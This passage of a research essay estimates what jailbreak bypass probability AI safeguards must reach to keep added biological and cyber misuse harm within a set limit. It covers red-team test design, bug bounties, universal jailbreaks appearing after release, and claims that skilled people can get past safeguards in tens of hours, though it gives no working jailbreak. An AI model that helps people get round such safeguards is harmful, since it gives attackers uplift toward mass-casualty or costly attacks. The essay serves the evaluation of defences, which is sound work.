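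Blocked attackers might also gain something. If harmless-looking questions gave everyone 1% of the full benefit, that would add 120 deaths a year. A gain of 0.5% would account for 60 of the 100 deaths allowed, and b(max) would fall from 0.8% to about 0.3%. A developer who aims for a limit of 100 deaths a year or fewer therefore has to consider what the model tells people without a jailbreak as carefully as it considers jailbreaks.

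### The same target from criterion lines

Criterion lines limit how often an event of a given size may happen, so this derivation starts from frequencies. In Righetti's results, AI help without safeguards raises the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths by 0.9 percentage points, from 0.15% to 1.05%. With safeguards, the added frequency is 0.009 × b per year, where b is the bypass probability.

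The British line, F = 0.01/N, allows events with 10,000 or more deaths once in a million years. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.009 gives a maximum bypass probability, b(max), of about 0.01%, or 1 in 9,000. The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², allows such events once in 100 billion years, and the same division gives a b(max) of about one in a billion.

This calculation takes both lines far beyond their intended use. They apply to single sites, and 10,000 deaths is 200 times HSE's 50-death point. A country with many sites accepts a much higher total risk. Britain has had some 1,400 major hazard sites, and if each used its full allowance on the extended line, an accident with 10,000 or more deaths could happen about once in 700 years. Judged against that total, b(max) would be about 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 9,000. The real total is much lower, because few of those sites could kill 10,000 people. It is hard to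 say whether an AI system used worldwide is more like one chemical plant or a whole industry.

A relative limit in the style of the NRC's 0.1% objectives fits the hazard better because it compares the added pandemic risk with the natural one. In the instructions to his reviewers, Righetti puts the yearly chance of a natural pandemic with about 100,000 deaths at 1 in 20. A rule that AI may add no more than 0.1% of that chance would allow one extra epidemic in 20,000 years, and b(max) would be about 1 in 180. Nobody has proposed this rule for AI.

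The table below puts the criteria side by side, using the published results throughout.

| Criterion | What it allows | b(max) |
|---|---|---|
| NRC objective for prompt deaths, applied to the world | 4,000 added deaths a year | 1 in 3 |
| L = 1,000 | 1,000 added deaths a year | 1 in 12 |
| L = 100 | 100 added deaths a year | 1 in 120 |
| 0.1% of the natural pandemic rate | One extra epidemic in 20,000 years | 1 in 180 |
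| L = 10 | 10 added deaths a year | 1 in 1,200 |
| British line at 10,000 deaths | One extra epidemic in 1 million years | 1 in 9,000 |
| Dutch line at 10,000 deaths | One extra epidemic in 100 billion years | 1 in 900 million |

The target changes by a factor of 7.5 million between L = 100 and the Dutch line. By comparison, estimates of how often STEM graduates would attempt an attack differ by a factor of 200, depending on the method. Even if two people agreed on every fact about attackers, viruses and AI, one could consider a bypass probability of 1 in 1,000 more than low enough and the other far too high.

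The lines are even stricter than the table shows, because a site has to stay below a criterion line at every death toll, not only at 10,000. If the median epidemic kills 1 million people, half of the added epidemics are at least that large, so without safeguards epidemics of that size or larger would occur at a rate of 0.45% a year. At that size, the British line allows one event in 100 million years, which requires a b(max) of 1 in 450,000. The Dutch line requires a b(max) of about 1 in 4.5 trillion.

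In practice, though, the disagreement is smaller than seven orders of magnitude, because hardly anyone would apply the Dutch line to AI. J. H. Bowen's old objection to such a limit, that nobody could show that a plant met it, would also apply in full. If the dispute is only over whether L should be 10 or 1,000, the target changes by a factor of 100, about as much as disputes about M can change it. But more data about terrorists will not settle the value of L, because it is a choice.

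Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge safeguards that do not have to meet a fixed target. Righetti values a death prevented at about $8.75 million, following the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so preventing 12,000 deaths a year would be worth about $100 billion. Each percentage point of b then adds 120 deaths a year, a loss of about $1 billion. Halving b from 1% to 0.5% would be worth about $525 million a year, compared with about $50 million for halving it from 0.1% to 0.05%. Under a rule like Britain's ALARP, developers would have to keep improving their safeguards until the next improvement cost grossly more than it was worth.

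### A survey that does not ask for the number of attackers

All of these targets rest on one model of how attacks happen. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) offers a partial check because its main questions skip the intermediate steps. The Forecasting Research Institute and its collaborators asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached various levels of skill. Respondents did not have to state M, although each must have had some rough idea of it.

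The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. If such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, the added 1.2 percentage points come to 30,000 deaths a year, and b(max) for L = 100 is 0.3%. This is close to the 0.4% from multiplying Righetti's inputs.

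The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of his inputs, although he writes that he did not know its median for the overall risk when he made his own estimate. The survey also covers epidemics caused by laboratory accidents, governments and larger groups, not just lone wolves. Another of its scenarios fits his model less well. When the experts assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median risk was 1.25%. Raising the figure for STEM graduates in Righetti's model from 11% to 50% gives a risk of about 3.6%, even with no change for people without STEM degrees. The experts must have expected fewer attempts or more failures at later stages, but we can't tell which from a single overall probability.

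Most of the survey's respondents thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's conditional forecasts imply that the experts' risk estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. However, a model that does well on a troubleshooting test may not be able to help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and a later experiment found little sign of such help.

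In that trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site in 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had language models. The difference, about five people versus four, was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Taken at face value, its result means that u was zero for these novices and models, so no limit on b would have been necessary, but the trial did not test experts or any later model.

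The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial before they knew its results, and 65 of them again afterwards. They had expected the models to help much more than they did, with a median forecast of 27% for the group that had access to them. Even so, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 did not change their answer.

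When asked to suppose that a future trial had found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the respondents raised their median estimate of the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. At 2.5 million deaths per outbreak, that increase would add an expected 10,000 deaths a year. For a limit of L = 100 deaths a year, the highest acceptable bypass probability, b(max), would then be 1%. The three approaches therefore give targets of 0.3% to 1% for the same limit, but the respondents disagreed widely about the risk. In the first round, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

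### How much risk the experts thought safeguards would remove

The 2025 survey also asked about the risk with safeguards in place. Starting from the scenario in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus, the median expert thought that a package of measures would reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The baseline was 0.3%, so the added risk fell from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, and the package removed 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89% of it. (The study's abstract mentions the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%. Using those two figures would give 92%, but they come from different scenarios.)

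If the jailbreak safeguards accounted for the whole reduction in risk, the remaining 11% would be the experts' implicit estimate of b. But the package also banned publishing the weights of the most capable models and legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening makes an attack harder even for someone who has the model's full help. If screening alone halved the added risk, the jailbreak safeguards would only have to stop about 79% of attackers to produce the same result, which implies a b of 21%.

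With these measures, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.1 percentage points above baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as close to baseline, which it is in relative terms. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the increase amounts to 2,500 extra expected deaths a year, which is 25 times a limit of 100 and 2.5 times a limit of 1,000.

This does not show that the experts thought the safeguards would fail such a limit, because people who estimate small probabilities tend to choose round numbers. The difference between 0.3% and 0.4% may mean little more than "slightly higher". The median expert would have had to answer 0.304% to express an added risk of 100 deaths a year.

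## A published calculation for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can estimate their number and cost from surveys of victims. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used such estimates to apply the same kind of formula to cybercrime, with harm in dollars instead of deaths. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the average loss when it does. A release multiplier then adjusts the result for how widely the developer makes the model available. It is 1 for public access, where anyone can sign up to use the model online, and close to 0 if only the developer's own staff can use it.

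Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, is the most common type of attack in their model. They assume that without AI there are 80 million phishing attacks a year, of which 10% succeed, and that each successful attack causes an average loss of $10,000, for a total of $80 billion a year. They then assume that a capable public AI model would add 20% more attacks, and that 12% of the new ones would succeed. The added harm is 80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

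They repeated this for ten types of attack, assuming a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table combines the types into five groups, ordered from the least to the most skilled attackers.

| Attacks | Harm a year without AI | Harm that AI adds under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
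| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

In the cyber calculation, all of the added harm comes from new attacks, whereas the formula M × b × u × D assumes that AI makes a fixed number of attempts more likely to succeed. The calculation omits that effect, although existing criminals could use the model too. If they reached the same success rates as the new attackers in the first three groups, they would add $96.5 billion of harm a year, for a total of about $164 billion.

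The model's most advanced skills hardly affect the result. The success rate for attacks on large companies comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, and using that rate lowers the total only to $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion, because the assumptions about phishing and fraud would stay the same. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, rather than basing the decision on the dollar figure.

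### Where the $500 billion comes from

The $500 billion baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which adds about $200 billion in losses to businesses and other organisations, $200 billion in losses to individuals and $100 billion in spending on prevention. Its 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The business figure is based on a British survey. In one year, 43% of firms had a security breach, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That averages about $700 across all firms. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, then scaled it up to the public sector and the rest of the world in proportion to economic output.

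The figure for individuals comes from an American survey of six kinds of crime. Those crimes made up about 30% of the relevant cases reported to the FBI in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues list 14% among their inputs but divide by 30% in the calculation. Dividing by 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the baseline to about $740 billion, which is within their range.

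Also, a fifth of the baseline is spending on prevention rather than losses from successful attacks, but Anterola and colleagues divide the whole amount among the ten types of attack. They describe the $500 billion as an order-of-magnitude anchor.

### How much exposure a developer can allow

The limit in this calculation is $1 billion of added harm a year. Dividing it by the harm under public access gives the largest acceptable release multiplier, just as dividing L by M × u × D gives b(max):

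$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

Access controls and safeguards together would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm that unrestricted public access would add, leaving an acceptable share of about 1.5%. That share would rise to 7.4% if the baseline were $100 billion and fall to 0.74% if it were $1 trillion. Including the help to existing criminals would lower the central figure from 1.5% to 0.6%.

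The next table shows how Anterola and colleagues expect different kinds of release to perform. High-safeguard access is open to the public but has filters, while trusted access is limited to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm across the baseline's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
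| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| High-safeguard access | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

High-safeguard access allows 58% of the harm expected under public access, which is 39 times the limit of 1.5%. Trusted access is below the limit by about a factor of three, but Anterola and colleagues say a developer should not rely on this without independent audits. Only internal use is clearly below the limit.

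The multipliers for trusted access vary because skilled attackers are harder to keep out. Each multiplier is the product of four factors, plus a term for leaks such as theft of the model. The factors are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how much work they can do with it, and how often the developer fails to detect them. Anterola and colleagues assume that only 1% of low-skill criminals would pass the identity checks, compared with nearly all attackers working for a government, who could pose as legitimate customers.

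The 1.5% is therefore not a value of b. A developer that lets in 10% of criminals could meet it by catching most of them before they do much damage, and one that lets in only 1% could miss it if those few carry out most of the attacks.

### Which numbers are guesses

The total baseline and the results of the simulated attack come from outside sources. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other numbers themselves, including how many attacks AI would add, most of the success rates and all the release multipliers. They also chose the inputs for the ten types of attack so that the losses added up to $500 billion. Petty crime's large share of the total is therefore an assumption.

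As a cross-check, the paper multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a large company. This gives an overall chance of 8.4%, compared with 60% in the simulation. The paper acknowledges the sevenfold gap but does not resolve it. Using 8.4% would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, so this input affects the total less than the inputs about petty crime do.

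Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does not help defenders. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from the first two groups, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the acceptable exposure would rise to 3.3%, but public access would still be far above the limit. They place the most weight on this conclusion, which holds across the whole range of the baseline. It is less secure than that suggests, because the range doesn't cover uncertainty in their guesses about new attacks. If those guesses were 70 times too high, the added harm would also be below $1 billion.

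The $1 billion limit is a choice too. It comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for millions of crimes over a year. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average loss above $1 billion: attacks on critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and attacks on a whole country ($10 billion). With the published inputs, public access would add one successful attack of these types about every 380 years. A model can therefore exceed the yearly limit by a factor of 68 while hardly ever causing an incident as large as the law specifies. Anterola and colleagues accept this and use the $1 billion only as a reference point for yearly harm.

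Choosing a different limit on harm can reverse the conclusion. Lukosiute and colleagues note that $100 billion is a commonly cited threshold for catastrophic harm, and that AI would have to increase cybercrime by about 20% to reach it. Public access would stay within that limit even without safeguards.

### The method of Murray and colleagues

The calculation builds on a more demanding procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

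1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, from past incidents where possible.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could pass tests of increasing difficulty.
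6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing each quantity at random from the experts' ranges many times.

The second step treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI may raise either one. Murray and colleagues expect more people to try when success is more likely, but the method does not model this effect.

In the fifth step, the experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. This can take a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also use language models to simulate experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware against small firms. It warns against basing decisions on its findings without further validation.

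Anterola and colleagues follow this method's structure but use their own estimates instead of panels and skip the simulation. The only range around their $67.9 billion figure therefore comes from the baseline.

### Frequent crimes and rare disasters

A yearly average is closer to actual yearly losses when attacks are frequent. Public access would add about 1.9 million successful phishing attacks a year. If they are independent, chance alone would change that number by about 1,400, or less than 0.1%, from year to year, so the expected loss would be close to what victims actually lose each year. By contrast, Righetti estimates about a 1% yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic with AI help, which implies about a 90% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. The actual number of deaths in a given year would therefore almost never be close to his expected 14,000.

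Frequent attacks also let analysts find out when they are wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the model needs revising. The same check would take decades for biological attacks.

But such a check would catch only large errors. An extra $67.9 billion is 14% of a baseline that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and $1 billion is only 0.2% of it. Repeating the same survey every year would help, since some of its errors would cancel out in the comparison, but it would not show whether AI caused any change. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect gradual increases due to AI, and suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom fraud gangs hire. The increase could therefore be many times the developer's $1 billion target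 without anyone seeing it in the yearly totals.

The target also gives little protection against disasters. The two most skilled groups of attackers account for $0.25 billion of the added harm. A developer could block everyone else, leave these two groups unhindered, and still meet the limit.

The inputs for these groups also look doubtful. They imply that without AI, there would be about seven successful attacks a year costing $3 billion or more each. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that two self-spreading programs from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that they were plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever. The baseline must therefore overstate how often such attacks happen. The small uplift assigned to skilled attackers may also be too low.

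Halstead and Righetti looked at such programs separately. Their risk model implies that a downloadable model without safeguards would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack alone, if it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest technical part of the work. For downloadable weights, Anterola and colleagues' inputs give only about $0.5 billion for the two most skilled groups combined. The comparison is rough, because the two studies assume different AI abilities and the first drew on a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents per round. It still suggests that a calculation dominated by phishing can miss a large part of the risk from rare attacks.

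Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost about $100 billion each. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental kill switch. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not how much a single outcome can differ from it. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

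### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same three-part formula for biological attacks but did not assign values to its parts, because they had almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks. Experts can still give estimates, as Righetti's reviewers did, but no one can check those estimates against outcomes.

The cyber figure is published even though it rests largely on guesses about cybercrime, because better data could replace them. A biological figure is not published because a wrong threshold might stay in force for years without anyone finding out.

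Part of the missing evidence is about what AI can do. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that covers a whole attack, that current models have not already mastered, and that several companies have validated, but they found none. Models score close to the maximum on tests of written knowledge, but those scores are weak evidence of practical ability. Anthropic's trials with experts come closer, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and their results are erratic. Scores with Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.97 times those without AI, up from 1.82 times for Opus 4, but the next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these changes could be noise.

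They also wanted experts to estimate how much AI helps at each stage, using a clear baseline and the same method across companies. The stages matter because an attacker must succeed at all of them. If attackers already succeed at a stage half the time, perfect help with it can at most double their overall chance of success, whereas help with a stage where they nearly always fail could raise that chance much more. Anterola and colleagues believe that AI has so far helped most with information and that practical work remains the main obstacle, though they expect automation to reduce that obstacle.

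For now they offer only a template for a threshold. Such a threshold would require stronger safeguards if AI multiplied the overall chance of success by a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would have to come from the practical stages. A group that includes Murray's organisation, SaferAI, is working on the missing estimates.

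## Testing whether a safeguard meets the target

Righetti's published results and a limit of 100 deaths a year imply a target of 1 in 120. The most direct way for a developer to test whether its safeguards meet this target would be to hire people to play the attacker, give each of them weeks to get the model's help with a whole project, and count how many succeed.

### How many testers it takes

Suppose n people independently try to bypass a safeguard and all fail. If the true bypass probability is b, the chance of this result is (1 − b)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of b that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining value is about 3/n, so b could still be about 3% after 100 failed attempts. To show that b is no higher than a target t, a developer therefore needs about 3/t attempts, all unsuccessful.

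| Criterion | Target for b | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 36 |
| L = 100 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) | 360 |
| L = 10 | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 |
| British line at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 9,000 (about 0.01%) | 27,000 |
| Dutch line at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 900 million | 2.7 billion |

The last test would need a third of the world's population. Bowen objected to very strict limits for reactors because nobody could show that a plant met them. The same objection applies here, and the difficulty can be quantified.

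The 360 trials are enough only if nobody gets through, and a single bypass raises the requirement to about 570. A safeguard also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the true bypass probability were 1 in 1,200, a tenth of the target, at least one of 360 testers would still get through about a quarter of the time.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money at this scale. If each trial cost $10,000 (an invented figure), 360 would cost $3.6 million. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and less than three months later its *System Card* (2026) described the successor, Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. If each tester worked for three months, the results would arrive after the next model. Changes to the safeguards also restart the count of trials, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that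 it had repeatedly altered its classifiers, both to strengthen them and to cut costs.

The testers also have to resemble real attackers. In Righetti's model with AI help, fewer than 1% of attempts come from people with a PhD in laboratory biology, so a representative group of 360 testers would include about three of them. If all three failed to bypass the safeguard, the probability that someone with their training could bypass it might still be as high as 63%. Because bypasses by these people would do the most harm, a developer would need a separate test with hundreds of skilled biologists.

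### Measuring effort instead of counting successes

Clymer and colleagues get more information from each tester by recording how far each one gets and how long it takes. Their paper describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm. It considers only novices who spend more than two weeks on an attack, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

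Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of an attack. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Red-teamers see the score and can try again. The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

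Account bans would disrupt this test because the red-teamers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, but tells them when it would have banned one and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team cannot use. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the number of hours that anyone worked.

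To turn hours into deaths, the developer needs four more things: the number of attempts a year, the deaths per success, how long attackers persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. The risk is again attempts times deaths per success times the chance of success, but the chance is now an average over attackers who give up at different times. Subtracting the risk with no model from the risk with the safeguarded one gives the added risk, U:

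U = R(post) − R(none)

R = M × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers stop at that time. (Clymer and colleagues write a for the number of attempts, M.) There are three versions of p(t): p(none) for no AI, p(pre) for the model before safeguards and p(post) for the model with them. The red team's results link the last two:

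p(post) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(pre) at time r/Q

An attacker with the unrestricted model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q units of time. The safeguards add E(r), the time needed to get r requests past them.

Suppose attackers make one request a day and the safeguards add two days to each. The attack then takes three times as long. All the figures in this example are invented.

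| | Stops after 1 month | Stops after 3 months | Stops after 9 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Chance of success, no AI | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Chance of success, unrestricted AI | 1% | 10% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Chance of success, AI with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 10% | 1.2% |

Someone who works against the safeguards for nine months makes as much progress as an unhindered attacker would in three months, which gives them a 10% chance of success. Someone who stops after a month has made only ten days' progress, which is too little to succeed.

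With 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the expected deaths are 700 a year with no AI, 5,700 with the unrestricted model and 1,200 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the deaths added by the model from 5,000 to 500 a year. Keeping nine in ten attackers from using the unrestricted model would have the same effect, so the equivalent value of b is 500 / 5,000, or 10%. For a limit of 10 added deaths a year, the target would be 1 in 500, and 10% is 50 times that.

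The paper's formula for the risk with no AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses p(pre), the curve for the unrestricted model, instead of p(none), which the paper defines for this purpose. Taken literally, the formula would give 1,200 − 5,700, or −4,500 added deaths a year, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would pass.

Even with the right curve, the result can be negative. If the safeguards made everything take nine times as long, the most persistent attackers would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 5% with no AI. According to the formula, the model would then prevent 600 deaths a year. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long they take. A real attacker would probably give up on the model and go back to books and search engines, so it seems safer to treat p(none) as a minimum.

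In the example, all 500 added deaths come from the 10% of attackers who persist for nine months. Red-teamers rarely work that long, so the developer has to extrapolate the part of the curve that accounts for most of the danger. The method needs fewer testers than a simple count, but it relies more on assumptions. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and think it suits harms that take many requests over several weeks. It works poorly if an attacker needs only a few answers.

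### A jailbreak that appears after release

Safeguards that pass a test before release may fail later, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers start at random times. When the jailbreak appears, those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with the unrestricted model.

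The risk rises gradually, because attackers still need time to do the work. In the example above, someone three months into an attempt has a 1% chance of success. With the jailbreak, that person could reach 10% in two more months instead of six. In the published simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare.

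Neither figure is an estimate for a real model. The simulation uses illustrative parameters, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month response time as arbitrary. The delay also depends on how far below its limit the model starts, since a model that starts just under the limit would exceed it almost immediately. The paper's pseudo-code seems to double-count the progress an attacker makes before the jailbreak. If the simulation did the same, it overstated the later risk, and the delay should have been longer.

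The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak quickly. The paper suggests continuous red-teaming, a bounty, and buying jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. The developer it describes retrains the safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic's experience suggests that pace may be hard to keep up. By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the latest of the jailbreaks its bounty and outside testers had found, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

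### What developers publish

Developers publish many figures about their safeguards, but most describe requests, techniques or ordinary users, not attackers. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets past the model falls from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But the 8.5% is a rate per request, and it seems to cover only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and account checks that OpenAI adds. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also concludes from offline tests, automated attacks and repeats of jailbreaks from earlier testing that the model is significantly more robust than its predecessor, but this compares the two models and doesn't estimate b.

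Other figures cover only one jailbreak technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak behind the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". An attacker whose first technique fails can try another, so b could be much higher than 1%.

Some of the most precise numbers measure how much safeguards inconvenience people who aren't attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. In August the company narrowed the biology classifier, which had been blocking almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, and that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. It gives no bypass rate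 from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update removed only false alarms or also raised b.

Bug bounties come closer, because their participants are trying to get past the safeguard. Anthropic's bounty asks approved hackers to get answers to eight biological questions that its classifiers would normally block. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) describes a similar programme for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which offers $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that gets all five test questions answered in a new chat. This is harder than a real attack, since an attacker could use a different prompt for each question.

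To estimate b from a bounty, an analyst would need to know how many people took part, how long each of them worked and how many succeeded. Anthropic has published a rough figure for the number of participants, but on the results it says only that extensive testing has turned up "a limited number of universal jailbreaks". A success rate per person means little without the time spent, because people who try for longer are more likely to succeed. If a hacker had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, one who kept trying at the same rate for six months would have about a 6% chance.

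Total hours have the same problem. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outside testers in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If an attempt takes 10 hours, this amounts to 100 failed attempts, and b could be as high as 3%. If an attempt takes 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, there were only about six, and b could be nearly 40%.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. By this it means jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. The share of attackers who succeed can differ from the share of days with a jailbreak, because it also depends on how long they need help. An attacker who needs help every week for months would be stuck most of the time,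 while one who can get everything in a single day only has to wait for a jailbreak to become available. Anthropic considers the first case much more likely, but says it has no confident view on whether a novice could get a useful plan from one session.

Testers and developers can also disagree about what counts as a bypass. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Under the definition of b, an answer counts only if it is about as useful as the unrestricted model's, so someone has to compare the two for every claimed success.

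Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is an attempt to make such judgements consistent. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it.

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

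These scores correspond loosely to parts of the formula. The first is related to u, while the other three affect how many attackers could use the jailbreak for a whole project. Adding the scores makes sense if they are logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. But a point must then represent the same factor in every score, and Anthropic does not say what that factor is. The scale also rates a jailbreak that someone has already found, whereas b depends on how likely attackers are to find one. The scale could help a developer decide what to fix first, but to help estimate b, it would need probabilities attached to each level and a version for biology.

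None of these publications gives a probability per attacker, and the latest risk assessments don't rely on one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with the judgements, but asks what result would have put the model over the next threshold for biological risk.

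### Does ten hours of work deter anyone?

A critic of Anthropic argued in an online discussion in 2026 that a skilled person can jailbreak basically any model in about 10 hours. The critic considered the safeguards at most a minor inconvenience, because someone who is serious about building a biological weapon will spend months on it. If an attacker works 20 hours a week for six months, 10 hours is about 2% of the project.

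Several people disagreed with the critic. One pointed out that the critic's main example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strongest safeguards did not cover at the time, and expected comparable help with biology to be much harder to get. A researcher who had helped to get past the biology safeguards estimated the work at closer to 40 hours, which is still only about 8% of the same project. The method was general, but the researchers reported it and Anthropic fixed the weakness. Nobody in the discussion knew how many similar weaknesses remained. The critic accepted that the example might have been wrong.

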